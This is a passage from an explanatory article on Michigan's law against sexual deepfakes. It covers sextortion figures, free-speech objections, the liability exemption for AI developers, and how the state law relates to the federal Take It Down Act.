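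Bierlein also pointed to a rise in sextortion involving synthetic media. Sextortion means threatening to release sexual images of someone unless the person pays or sends more. Sanilac Broadcasting's *Rep. Bierlein's bill against deep fakes advances to Michigan Senate* supported this with a federal figure of more than 13,000 reports of online financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023. That figure includes cases with genuine images, so it doesn't show how many involved deepfakes. According to NPR Illinois (2024), the offender typically poses as a girl online and tricks a teenage boy into sending pictures of himself, or into believing that the offender already has some.

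The Michigan law is also a poor match for these cases because extortion was already a crime and Michigan prosecutors would struggle to reach the offenders. They are usually abroad, mainly in West Africa and Southeast Asia, according to Manning Live's *FBI warns about extortion of minors*. The law would help more against a classmate, a colleague or a former partner.

Bierlein's broader claim has better support. In a June 2023 notice, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, the FBI said it had seen more sextortion victims report fake images made from their social media posts or video chats. The FBI gave no count, so this evidence doesn't show what share of the 13,000 reports involved a deepfake.

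### Free speech and the role of technology companies

Bridge Michigan reported that some people feared the 2024 bills would encroach on First Amendment rights. The worry is reasonable, because American courts protect much false and offensive speech, and this law punishes people for the content of a picture. Its supporters can reply that it covers only realistic sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, where the maker should expect harm. It does not cover a crude drawing of a governor, and its public-interest exception leaves room for journalism.

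I think this reply works well for sharing deepfakes but less well for making them. The Act can apply to someone who makes an image and never shows it to anyone, if that person should have known that making or distributing it would cause harm. The lower standard of intent is another difficulty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness to punish someone for a threat. A defendant could argue that the same should apply to deepfakes. If a court agreed, the test that the sponsors dropped after 2024 would have been safer. But *Counterman* concerned only threats, and judges may well see intimate deepfakes as closer to an invasion of privacy.

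Morgan's amendment raised the separate question of how much responsibility should fall on the companies whose tools make the images. A victim has to discover the deepfake, work out who made it and find a lawyer, and the maker may be anonymous or have no money. A developer could prevent many of these images from being made. Under the Act, however, the developer of a general-purpose tool can qualify for the exemption by banning explicit deepfakes in its terms of service. The Act doesn't require filters or specify how hard the company must try to enforce its ban.

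The case for the exemption is that image generators have many legitimate uses, and developers can't foresee everything customers will do with them. The exemption also doesn't protect the worst offenders, which are apps built or advertised for "undressing" people without their consent. That line seems sensible, but the Legislature could have asked general-purpose developers for reasonable safeguards as well as a rule in their terms of use.

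The exemption's wording may also cause problems. It protects developers from liability "for providing the transmission infrastructure or access to content created by another person", which describes a broadband company or a website much better than a company whose model generates the picture. A court would have to decide whether the user or the company's system created the content.

### Federal law and Bierlein's views on AI

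In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people online without their consent, including deepfakes. Unlike the Michigan law, it also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Bierlein still said that August that there "just hasn't been a lot of federal action" on deepfakes and that it was better for Michigan "to not wait around".

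Michigan's law still adds to the federal act, which punishes publishing a deepfake or threatening to publish one but doesn't ban making one or let victims sue the maker. If the man in the example had posted the picture on a social media site, his colleague could have used federal law to get it taken down and state law to claim damages from him. Federal and state prosecutors could each have brought charges, because the Michigan act leaves other criminal laws in place.

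Michigan Public noted in the same report that early versions of that summer's federal budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI. Bierlein's remark about not waiting suggests he wouldn't have welcomed such a ban, at least for intimate deepfakes, but the report doesn't quote him on it.

At the signing, Bierlein said technology should improve lives and not exploit them, according to *Governor Whitmer Signs Bills to Protect Michiganders from Sexual Exploitation* (Office of Governor Gretchen Whitmer, 2025). Tsernoglou, also at the signing, called the law an early stage in a "long, bumpy journey" toward regulating AI. Bierlein's remarks on the bill were about privacy, dignity and people who misuse the technology, and did not address the risks of advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control.
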